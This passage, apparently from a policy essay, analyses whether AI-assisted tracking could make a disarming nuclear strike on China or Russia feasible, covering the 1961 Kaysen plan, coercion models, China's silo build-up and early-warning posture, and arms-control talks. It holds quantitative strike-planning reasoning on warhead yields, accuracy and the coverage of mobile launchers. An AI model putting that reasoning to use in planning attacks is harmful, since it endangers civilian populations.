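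The president would have to rely on intelligence that nobody could fully verify. If an AI system estimated a 97% chance of complete success, the president and the generals would have no past disarming strikes to check that number against. A second AI system trained on the same data might make the same mistakes.

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a mistake by an AI chatbot nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated across the military claiming that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops were preparing to board it, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped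 the operation.

According to CNN's account, as reported in Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable.

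CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said that the false report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, suggests that the incident could have led to human extinction. That seems exaggerated, since the plan was to board a cargo ship and China could have responded in many ways short of war.

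Officials caught this mistake because they had time to examine one report about one ship. A disarming strike on China would depend on thousands of judgements about trucks, submarines and communication links, and officials might have only hours to check them. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets.

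American forces also struck a school during the Iran war. Military Times reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, which helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. According to preliminary findings, the school was hit because of outdated intelligence that did not show it was there, so the failure may have been due more to old data than to the software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

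The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* notes that the Trump administration repeated this commitment in May 2026. This rule would stop a machine from ordering a strike by itself, but it might not stop bad intelligence from reaching the president. In the ship incident, a human analyst read the chatbot's answer and passed it on.

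Leaders sometimes act despite uncertainty. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq because of weapons that turned out not to exist. Attacking China would be much riskier, but the case shows that a president can be confident in a mistaken judgment about another country's weapons.

### The nuclear taboo and low-yield weapons

A president who trusted the plan might still refuse to use nuclear weapons first. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States did not use them in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War. She thinks leaders had also come to see nuclear use as morally unacceptable.

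Surveys suggest that the American public feels this taboo less strongly. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about attacking an al-Qaeda weapons laboratory. Only about a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino found that most respondents would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. However, respondents do not have to live with the decision, and Iran could not have destroyed American cities in return.

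Lieber and Press argued in *The Nukes We Need* (2009) that accurate low-yield weapons could make a counterforce strike much less deadly. They modelled an attack on the 20 silos that then held China's long-range missiles. High-yield warheads exploding at ground level would have killed three to four million people, mostly through fallout. Low-yield weapons exploding in the air would have killed fewer than 1,000, because a fireball that does not touch the ground lifts little soil and so produces little fallout.

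The comparison is fair for remote silos, but the weapons would have to be extremely accurate. The distance at which a warhead destroys a silo scales with the cube root of its yield, so replacing a 335-kiloton warhead with a 0.3-kiloton one would cut that distance by a factor of about ten. A missile that now typically misses by 120 metres would have to miss by only about 12 to be equally effective.

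Low-yield weapons are poorly suited to destroying mobile launchers. A 100-kiloton explosion destroys a launcher within 2.9 kilometres, but by the same rule a 0.3-kiloton explosion would destroy one only within about 400 metres. A launcher moving at 40 km/h could cover that distance in less than 40 seconds. Hitting everywhere it could reach during a 12-minute missile flight would take nearly 600 of the 0.3-kiloton weapons, compared with 13 of the 100-kiloton ones. The United States would have to either track the launcher almost until impact or use larger warheads and kill many more people.

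A strike on a large arsenal would also hit ports, airfields and command posts, some of them near cities. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated in 2001 that an attack on Russia's nuclear forces with about 1,300 warheads would kill eight to twelve million people. Smaller weapons would reduce that number, though probably not to anything like 1,000, and they would not protect Americans from the missiles that survived. Low-yield weapons might therefore sway a president who was reluctant to kill civilians abroad, but not one who feared retaliation.

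### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the United States could have attacked it without risking nuclear retaliation. Some people wanted to exploit this, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

President Truman did not order an attack on the Soviet Union. He told advisers in 1948 that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He also had few bombs, with nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its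 army from advancing into Western Europe.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, which shows that a state might not attack even when its rival has none. But Truman never had the option of a quick victory. A president who could destroy China's nuclear arsenal in an hour would face a different choice, although China would still have its army, navy and conventional missiles.

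### The first-strike study of 1961

The Berlin crisis of 1961 is a closer parallel. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening to give East Germany control over access to West Berlin. The United States had more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs, according to The American Prospect (1994), while the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the American mainland.

The American war plan, SIOP-62, offered the president little except enormous destruction. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the full attack would also have killed about 104 million people in China, which had no part in the dispute over Berlin. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, objected that SIOP-62 was essentially a plan for responding to a Soviet attack and might not suit the Berlin crisis.

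Kaysen, a White House aide, instead outlined a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. According to Fred Kaplan's *JFK's First-Strike Plan* (2001), the attack would have used about 55 bombers against 88 aiming points, most of them at bomber bases, and killed between half a million and a million Soviet citizens. The National Security Archive explains that Kaysen wanted to spare Soviet cities so that Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American ones.

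Kaysen acknowledged the plan was risky. In an earlier book, *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Kaplan reports that the planners thought surviving Soviet weapons might kill two or three million Americans, or as many as 10 to 15 million. Soviet bombers and shorter-range missiles could also have devastated Western Europe. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Kennedy that September that some Soviet long-range weapons would probably hit the United States even if it struck first.

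According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy knew about the plan but was more interested in finding ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. The failed Bay of Pigs invasion in April had already shaken his confidence in the CIA and the Joint Chiefs, whose intelligence and planning he would have had to trust. Kaysen later said that he and his colleague Henry Rowen never urged anyone to adopt the plan, according to a summary of Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen* (1986).

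The crisis eased that autumn without fighting, so nobody knows what Kennedy would have done if Soviet troops had attacked West Berlin. His restraint is good evidence that the prospect of losing a few million people can deter a much stronger state while it still has peaceful options. It is weaker evidence about a president who expected to lose nobody, or who thought a nuclear war was about to start anyway.

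### Whether nuclear superiority wins concessions

A president unwilling to strike might still benefit if Chinese or Russian leaders feared a strike enough to make concessions. Political scientists disagree about how often nuclear superiority has brought this kind of leverage.

Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority has often helped states get their way in crises. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. The side with more nuclear weapons achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 pairings (54%), while the side with fewer did so in four (15%). He reasons that a state expecting to suffer less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one, so its opponent is more likely to back down first.

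Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for other states. They argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for making demands, because the target doubts that the state threatening it would use them over a limited dispute.

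Both sets of data have weaknesses. Kroenig enters each pairing twice, once from each side, so his 52 observations contain much less information than 52 independent ones would. The results also depend on judgments about who won. Kroenig counts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an American victory because the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, but Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey in return. If just three of the 14 wins were counted as draws, the probability of getting such a large gap by chance would rise from less than 1% to about 6% in a simple statistical test.

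Sechser and Fuhrmann's data cover only open threats, so they miss any case in which a weaker state gave way quietly because it feared a nuclear rival. Nuclear states might also make harder demands than other states do. The findings are strong evidence against the idea that owning nuclear weapons makes threats succeed, but they do not directly measure the advantage of having far more of them than a nuclear-armed opponent.

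The American nuclear monopoly gives Sechser and Fuhrmann some support. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when he had no nuclear weapons. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not lift the blockade until May 1949, after an airlift had supplied the city for almost a year. But he did not shoot down the supply planes, and the American bomb may have been one reason.

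In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling gave a reason why warhead numbers might matter less than they seem to. If neither side can win a nuclear war, a crisis becomes a contest over who will accept more risk of one. Robert Jervis developed this view in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), arguing that once each side can destroy the other, extra warheads change little and the side that cares more about the dispute has the advantage.

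A simple model shows when this argument stops working. Suppose a state gains v if it holds firm and avoids war, loses c if there is a nuclear war, and gets nothing if it backs down. It should hold firm as long as the risk of war is below

v ÷ (v + c)

In this invented example, a dispute over Taiwan is worth 10 to China and 3 to the United States, and China would lose 100 in a nuclear war.

| Cost of nuclear war to the United States | Highest risk it would accept | Highest risk China would accept |
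|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 30 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 23% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 9.1% |

Halving the damage to the United States would still leave China willing to run more risk than the United States, as Schelling and Jervis would expect. The United States would have to cut the damage by more than 70% to become the more willing side. If it could disarm China almost completely, its advantage would be overwhelming, even though China cared more about Taiwan. Schelling and Jervis's argument therefore holds up well when the United States has ordinary nuclear superiority, but not when it can nearly disarm China.

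For coercion to work, China would also have to believe that the United States had a first-strike advantage. Green and Long discuss this problem in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). If the United States revealed how it tracked mobile launchers, China could change how it hid them, but if Washington kept the method secret, Chinese leaders might not know they had a reason to concede. The secret weapons most useful in a disarming strike may therefore do little to help the United States coerce China.

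Superiority might still discourage a rival from starting a fight. The Heritage Foundation (2026) cites an argument by the political scientist Vipin Narang that damage-limitation capabilities have a "downdraft effect", because a rival that expects to do badly in a nuclear war will be more careful about starting a smaller one. Holding back is a smaller step for the rival than making a concession, since Chinese leaders could decide not to invade Taiwan without publicly giving anything up.

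### Limiting damage once a war has begun

If China seemed about to launch its missiles anyway, an American president might accept a strike that was far from perfect. Suppose the president thinks China might launch all its warheads that can reach the United States, and is certain it will launch any that survive an American strike. Striking first then reduces the average number of warheads launched if the chance of a Chinese attack is higher than the share of warheads that would survive.

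| Chinese warheads destroyed | Warheads that survive | A strike reduces the average if the chance of a Chinese attack is above | The same if missile defence stops ten warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 20 | 20% | 11% |
| 95% | 5 | 5% | 0% |

Long before AI made a disarming strike possible, it could affect Washington's decision about whether to strike first. If better tracking raised the share of China's warheads that a US strike would destroy from 80% to 95%, the chance of a Chinese attack needed to make striking first look worthwhile would fall from one in five to one in twenty.

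The calculation makes a strike look better than it is. If the United States waited, China might use only a few nuclear weapons, or none, and both governments would have time to stop the war. Striking would turn a possible nuclear attack on the United States into a nearly certain one, and even five warheads could kill millions of people.

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Optimal Deterrence* that rivals' forces are too hard to destroy for counterforce to bring meaningful benefits. His objection is strongest in a war that has already begun, when China would probably have dispersed its launchers and submarines. Live tracking by AI would be most valuable then, but China would also be attacking the satellites that supplied the images.

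### American policy in 2026

The Department of Defense's 2024 report is the latest official public account of American targeting policy. It requires forces that can reduce an opponent's ability to use nuclear weapons against the United States and its allies, and it rejects a strategy based on threatening cities or on keeping only a minimal arsenal. All plans must comply with the law of armed conflict. The report also calls for the ability to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the report doesn't make clear whether American forces must be able to limit damage from several of them at once.

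The United States has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Its 2018 and 2022 policy reviews both allowed first use in extreme circumstances. The Trump administration's 2026 defence strategy promises never to leave the country "vulnerable to nuclear blackmail", as CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes.

The administration is reviewing its nuclear strategy. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) cites an NBC News report that the review would place less emphasis on damage limitation and more on shorter-range, lower-yield weapons for regional wars. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate".

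Colby said he had no policy change to announce and that the Pentagon would not publish the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told the site that the United States would keep its ability to limit damage from either Russia or China, but seemed to be putting off the problem of doing so against both at once.

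The shift has critics on both sides. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) welcomes a smaller role for damage limitation but opposes adding tactical weapons. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the Pentagon in November to drop the tactical plans. *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (Kroenig and Rosenstein, 2025) calls for more deployed warheads as well as new regional weapons.

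Congress is already preparing for a larger long-range force. It has paid to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on its Minuteman III missiles. The United States could aim these warheads at Chinese silos even if Colby succeeds in making damage limitation a lower priority.

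## How China is likely to respond

Chinese military researchers already warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chris Buckley of the *New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies and published the results on 23 November 2026. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing estimated that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

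The 90-second figure is a projection, and no public evidence suggests that American commanders work at close to that speed. Such speed would make little difference to a planned surprise attack, which Washington could take weeks to decide on. It would matter more against a moving launcher. In the earlier example of a launcher crossing open country while a missile flies for 12 minutes, an attacker who acted on a satellite picture in 90 seconds instead of 15 minutes would need about 16 warheads instead of 62. But a president would probably approve the whole strike once, so most of this reduction would have to come from officers and software handling targets faster after that approval.

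Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told the *Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI. He added that AI will now shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch (Noude, 2026, *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*).

### What Chinese researchers have written

This worry predates the current generation of AI. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) describes a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. Chen and Zhu argued that AI could be dangerous even if it only made Chinese retaliation less credible, without destroying China's ability to retaliate. In their view, American work on tracking mobile launchers had already increased concern in China and Russia. They suggested that a defender could attack the enemy's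 sensors, deceive the software behind them or build stronger silos. They also feared that an arms race would push countries into deploying unsafe AI.

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes similar fears in more recent work. Citing a 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, it reports a concern that AI could expose China's launch facilities on land and at sea to precise conventional and nuclear strikes, and could give American missile defences more accurate warning, so that fewer of the surviving missiles would get through.

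These studies are good evidence of Chinese specialists' worries, but a poor guide to what American forces can do. Saalman notes that Western writing informs much of the Chinese research, so some of it may repeat American predictions. Noude points out that the *Times* article includes no official statement from Beijing. Some Chinese authors also see benefits. Chen and Zhu thought that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other, and an academic at Dalian Maritime University hoped in 2022 that AI would reduce errors in early warning.

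Official documents are vaguer but suggest much the same. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 calls for a "lean and effective" nuclear force with early warning, command and control, rapid response and the ability to penetrate missile defences. China's leaders have long used that phrase for an arsenal that is small but sufficient, as CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) recounts, but the arsenal is no longer very small.

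### More warheads and more silos

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from about 620 now. China would have to add about 95 a year, compared with about 60 a year over the past five years, when the stockpile roughly doubled. The Pentagon reported slower production in 2024.

American forecasts of China's arsenal have often been wrong. Kristensen and colleagues recall that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. They consider 1,000 warheads by 2030 feasible with the uranium and plutonium China already has. China would need new material to go far beyond that, perhaps from two reactors that it describes as civilian.

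More warheads would help China against both better tracking and missile defence. If an American strike destroyed 95% of China's warheads, 31 would survive from an arsenal of 620, or 50 from an arsenal of 1,000. With its 44 interceptors, the United States could engage only 11 of the surviving warheads if it fired four at each.

Since March 2020, China has been building roughly 320 silos in its northern deserts, which would force an attacker to use up warheads. Sending two warheads to each silo would take 640. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos with missiles. If exactly 100 were loaded and American analysts knew which ones, the United States could target only those and save 440 warheads. AI might help analysts identify the loaded silos by tracking trucks and maintenance crews for months, which gives China a reason to cover the silos or to send the same vehicles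 to empty ones.

In the spring of 2024, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. They think crews were probably repairing faulty lids, since American intelligence had reported that corruption had left some silos unable to launch their missiles properly. Chinese leaders may therefore have had reasons to doubt their deterrent that were unrelated to American technology.

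The new silos have also strengthened the case in Washington for a larger American force. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, saying that China was expanding its arsenal "at a breathtaking pace". If the United States adds warheads in response, it will be able to target the silos more easily, and China will have a reason to build more. Accurate warheads could destroy nearly all of the silos, according to the CSIS model of a strike on China, so the missiles inside would be much more useful if China could launch them before the warheads arrived.

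### Early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon believes China had five missile-warning satellites by early 2025, two more than CSIS counted. The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. A missile from the American Midwest takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so Chinese leaders would have about 26 minutes to decide and launch. If a submarine fired a missile that took 12 minutes, they would have only about eight.

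An early warning counterstrike would defeat the most mature American counterforce capability, accurate strikes on fixed silos. But it would work only for missiles already fitted with warheads, and China still stores most of its warheads separately. To be ready for a surprise attack, China would have to keep more missiles armed in peacetime, so a false alarm could lead to a launch.

The United States requires both satellites and ground radars to confirm an attack. China has both, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably doesn't require confirmation from each. Chinese researchers seem more interested in using AI to merge data from both into a single assessment.

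An invented example shows what China might lose by merging the data. Suppose the satellites and the radars each produce one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm at the same time about once every 26,000 years. Suppose instead that a program combines the data and can report an attack based on only one of the two systems. If it accepts one in 100 of the false alarms as real, it will report a nonexistent attack about once every 50 years.

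The figure of 26,000 years is far too reassuring, since a cyberattack or a faulty software update could mislead both sensors at once. But officers who see the two sets of data separately can at least notice when the data conflict. If they see only a merged result with 98% confidence, they may not know that the result came almost entirely from one satellite.

China has an understandable reason not to wait for radar to confirm a satellite warning. A satellite can detect a missile's flame soon after launch, but a ground radar can't detect the warhead until it comes within range. If a radar detected a warhead 3,000 km away, travelling at 7 km a second, impact would be about seven minutes away. Chinese leaders could lose nearly three-quarters of their 26 minutes by insisting on radar confirmation.

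Richter and Tom find other signs that China puts speed first. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was failing to detect a real threat. More recently, the head of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

Chinese experts know the danger of automatic nuclear retaliation. In 2021 an article in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against it. In the 1983 case, Soviet satellites mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged that the alarm was false. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation, though they acknowledge that its real launch rules are secret. Their conclusion rests partly on what Chinese journals do not discuss, but the army might have safeguards that nobody writes about.

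American AI could make false alarms more likely and harder to recognise. Two Chinese military institutes published an analysis this year of the danger of AI amplifying false data. In September, American and Chinese security experts who hold regular unofficial talks warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

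Better warning might also calm Chinese leaders. Kristensen and colleagues note that the United States and Russia both describe their own ability to launch quickly as stabilising, and that a more capable Chinese force might make Beijing less likely to overreact. A calming effect is more plausible if the new satellites work well and China's leaders don't feel they must launch within minutes.

### Submarines and off-road launchers

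China is also making its missiles harder to find. On 6 July 2026, one of its submarines fired a missile that landed in the Pacific more than 7,200 km away. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2, flying to its full range for the first time. That would be an odd choice, because the Pentagon thinks China has already replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. The test showed that a Chinese crew could fire a missile that far, but not that China had gained a new way to reach the American mainland.

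Satellites and software built to find mobile missile launchers on land would not find submarines at sea. China has six missile submarines and is building more, which could bring its fleet to eight or ten. They would be a better safeguard against a surprise attack if their missiles carried nuclear warheads in peacetime, but China's leaders have historically been reluctant to give the armed services custody of warheads. American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that submarines on patrol do carry them, though nobody has confirmed it. Xi's purges of senior officers suggest that he may not trust the military enough to allow this.

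An armed submarine would need reliable communications, or a commander with authority to act without them. American and allied forces already try to follow these submarines, and a collision with one that carried nuclear weapons could itself start a crisis.

Seven Chinese brigades now have the DF-31AG, a mobile launcher that handles rough ground better than its predecessor. An attacker needs far more warheads to be sure of hitting a launcher that can leave the road. But a launcher hidden far from its base is harder for China to guard, and its crew may lose contact with their commanders.

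### Missiles that evade defences

Some studies in the *Times* review examine how AI could help hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles get past defences. Saalman lists China's DF-26 ballistic missile and hypersonic glide vehicles, which steer through the upper atmosphere, among the weapons thought to use AI for guidance or manoeuvring.

Software could help a warhead evade an interceptor because the last moments of an interception leave no time for a human controller. If the two were closing at 10 km a second, and the warhead detected the interceptor 100 km away, it would have ten seconds to react. Accelerating sideways at 1 g for those ten seconds would move it almost 500 metres. The interceptor can steer too, so the software would have to time the manoeuvre well. The warhead would also need sensors and fuel, and the missile might have to carry fewer warheads or decoys to make room for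 them.

In July 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes. A weapon like this could approach the United States from the south and avoid interceptors placed to meet missiles coming over the Arctic. American leaders might not know its target until very late, and might fear a surprise attack on Washington. They would then want to make decisions faster, as the researchers at the Academy of Military Science fear.

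### Whether AI explains the build-up

Recent progress in AI cannot have started China's nuclear build-up. China began developing the DF-41, its newest widely deployed intercontinental missile, in the late 1990s. In December 2012, less than three weeks after taking power, Xi told the generals in charge of China's missiles to plan for military intervention by a "powerful enemy", the usual Chinese term for the United States. Work on the silo fields began more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Chen and Zhu had written about AI and mobile launchers by then, but their university report is weak evidence of what persuaded Xi.

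Kristensen and colleagues think China decided to build the silos for several reasons, including protecting its missiles from a first strike, overcoming missile defence and gaining prestige. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, Taylor Fravel, Henrik Hiim and Magnus Trøan argued that American strategy was the main factor driving China to build a more survivable force. Others believe China wants leverage over Taiwan, since a larger arsenal could discourage the United States from intervening, or from using nuclear weapons first if it were losing.

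Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on politics. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he argues that Chinese leaders have come to see the United States as deeply hostile and believe that greater nuclear strength will make it accept China's rise. In his view, they wanted a larger arsenal without first working out exactly how many weapons they needed to retaliate. This fits the speed of the build-up and China's difficulty in explaining it. If he is right, American promises about AI or missile defence would have a limited effect.

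Every one of these explanations predicts more warheads, so the total says little about which is right. The kinds of weapon China builds, and how it operates them, are better evidence:

| Main motive | What one would expect China to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being disarmed | Improve warning, and keep more missiles armed and on the move | New satellites and submarine patrols fit; storing most warheads separately fits less well |
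| Missile defence | Add decoys, glide vehicles and missiles with several warheads | The 2021 test fits; the new silos seem to be for single-warhead missiles |
| Conventional precision weapons | Put missiles where those weapons cannot reach | The new silo fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles |
| Prestige | Display the weapons and approach American numbers | Military parades fit; near-silence about the silos does not |
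| Leverage over Taiwan | Build accurate, low-yield regional weapons | The DF-26 fits, but most of these missiles probably have conventional missions |

China has said little publicly about its missile silos, though it has not denied that they exist. When a reporter asked in December 2025 about the Pentagon's claim that more than 100 were loaded, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that the United States was telling such stories to justify upgrading its own nuclear forces (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on December 23, 2025*). China may want Washington to see the silos without having to defend them in public.

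The next few years should provide better evidence of China's motives. If missile defence is the main one, China is likely to add decoys and warheads faster as Golden Dome progresses, and to slow down if Congress cancels it. If fear of AI matters most, China is likely to put more effort into longer patrols, tunnels, decoys and ways for crews to act when they lose contact. If the arsenal kept growing even after American programmes had failed, that would support Zhao's account. For now, AI seems to give China a reason to continue a build-up it began for other reasons, and perhaps to rely more on launching quickly.

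### What China has accepted in nuclear talks

China has accepted general principles and some dialogue, but no limits on its arsenal. It held talks on nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In September 2024 it notified the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No official talks followed, and a Chinese white paper a year later referred only to human control over "relevant weapons systems".

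The Trump administration has pressed China to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia. In February 2026 a Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, refused, saying that China's forces were not in the same league as theirs, according to Yeni Şafak's *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks* (2026). After visiting Beijing in May, President Trump said he had received "a very positive response" on denuclearisation. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. In October, Mao said that joining such talks at this stage would be unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026).

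At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, China agreed to a dialogue with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear risks, but the three governments set no timetable and announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement omitted China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. The omission could signal flexibility, but Trump said the same day that China still asks whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. After such a cut, the American stockpile would still be about 1,700, nearly three times the size of China's.

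China's small arsenal also gives it a reason to keep secrets. An attacker that has found 120 launchers can't be sure of destroying every one if it doesn't know whether China has 120 or 132. If China honestly declared its total, the attacker would know whether to keep looking. For decades China relied on this kind of doubt to deter an attack, as Wu explains in work on "first strike uncertainty."

AI makes some traditional forms of openness riskier. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States could ask Moscow several times a year to bring mobile launchers into the open so that satellites could count them. If China agreed to do the same today, American engineers would get correctly labelled pictures of Chinese launchers, which they could use to train recognition software.

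China could be more open about some things without revealing where its launchers are. It could give notice of missile tests, explain how it guards against false alarms or set up a hotline for cyber incidents. It could even declare its total number of warheads, which would give an attacker much less information about what it has to find than a count of launchers would. Secrecy also has a drawback for China, because it encourages American planners to assume the worst.

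Limits on the size of its arsenal are harder for China to accept. According to Noude, the *Times* suggests that fear of American AI could make Beijing less open to them. If better tracking raised the share of Chinese warheads that an American strike would destroy from 90% to 95%, China would need twice as many warheads for the same number to survive. A treaty that froze its arsenal at today's size would forbid it from building them. China could ask for limits on American missile defences in return, but Washington is expanding them.

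## How Russia is likely to respond

China is still building a force that could survive an American attack, but Russia has had one for decades. If an American strike destroyed 98% of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 36 would be left, slightly more than China would have after losing 95% of its whole stockpile. Russian crews also have long practice in launching on warning, and their silo and submarine missiles already carry warheads. Russia's main disadvantage is that it has little prospect of matching American AI, so it has to rely on having many warheads, hiding them and launching them quickly.

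### An old fear of disarmament

Moscow worried about a disarming strike long before modern AI. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that accurate conventional weapons were becoming nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited both countries' missile defences for 30 years. In 2018 President Putin presented six new weapons as Russia's answer (Cole, 2026, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*).

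Russia and China described the danger most fully in May 2025, in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2025). They accused unnamed nuclear powers of deploying weapons for "decapitating and disarming strikes" and planning to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike" with missile defences. Pimpale proposes much the same combination. The joint statement condemns Golden Dome at length but mentions AI only once, in a sentence about cooperation on its military uses.

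The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists the military risks that nuclear deterrence is supposed to neutralise, including missile defence, precision non-nuclear weapons, unmanned combat vehicles and strike weapons in space. The list does not include AI, although AI could improve every weapon on it.

In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich (2025) describes how large satellite constellations could help target strikes on land and at sea, with AI analysing their data. He considers attacks on nuclear command systems the greatest threat connected with space. But he does not think any of these technologies is destabilising in itself, because much depends on how states use them and almost every advance prompts a countermeasure. He also expects that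 governments will learn AI's limits as its use spreads.

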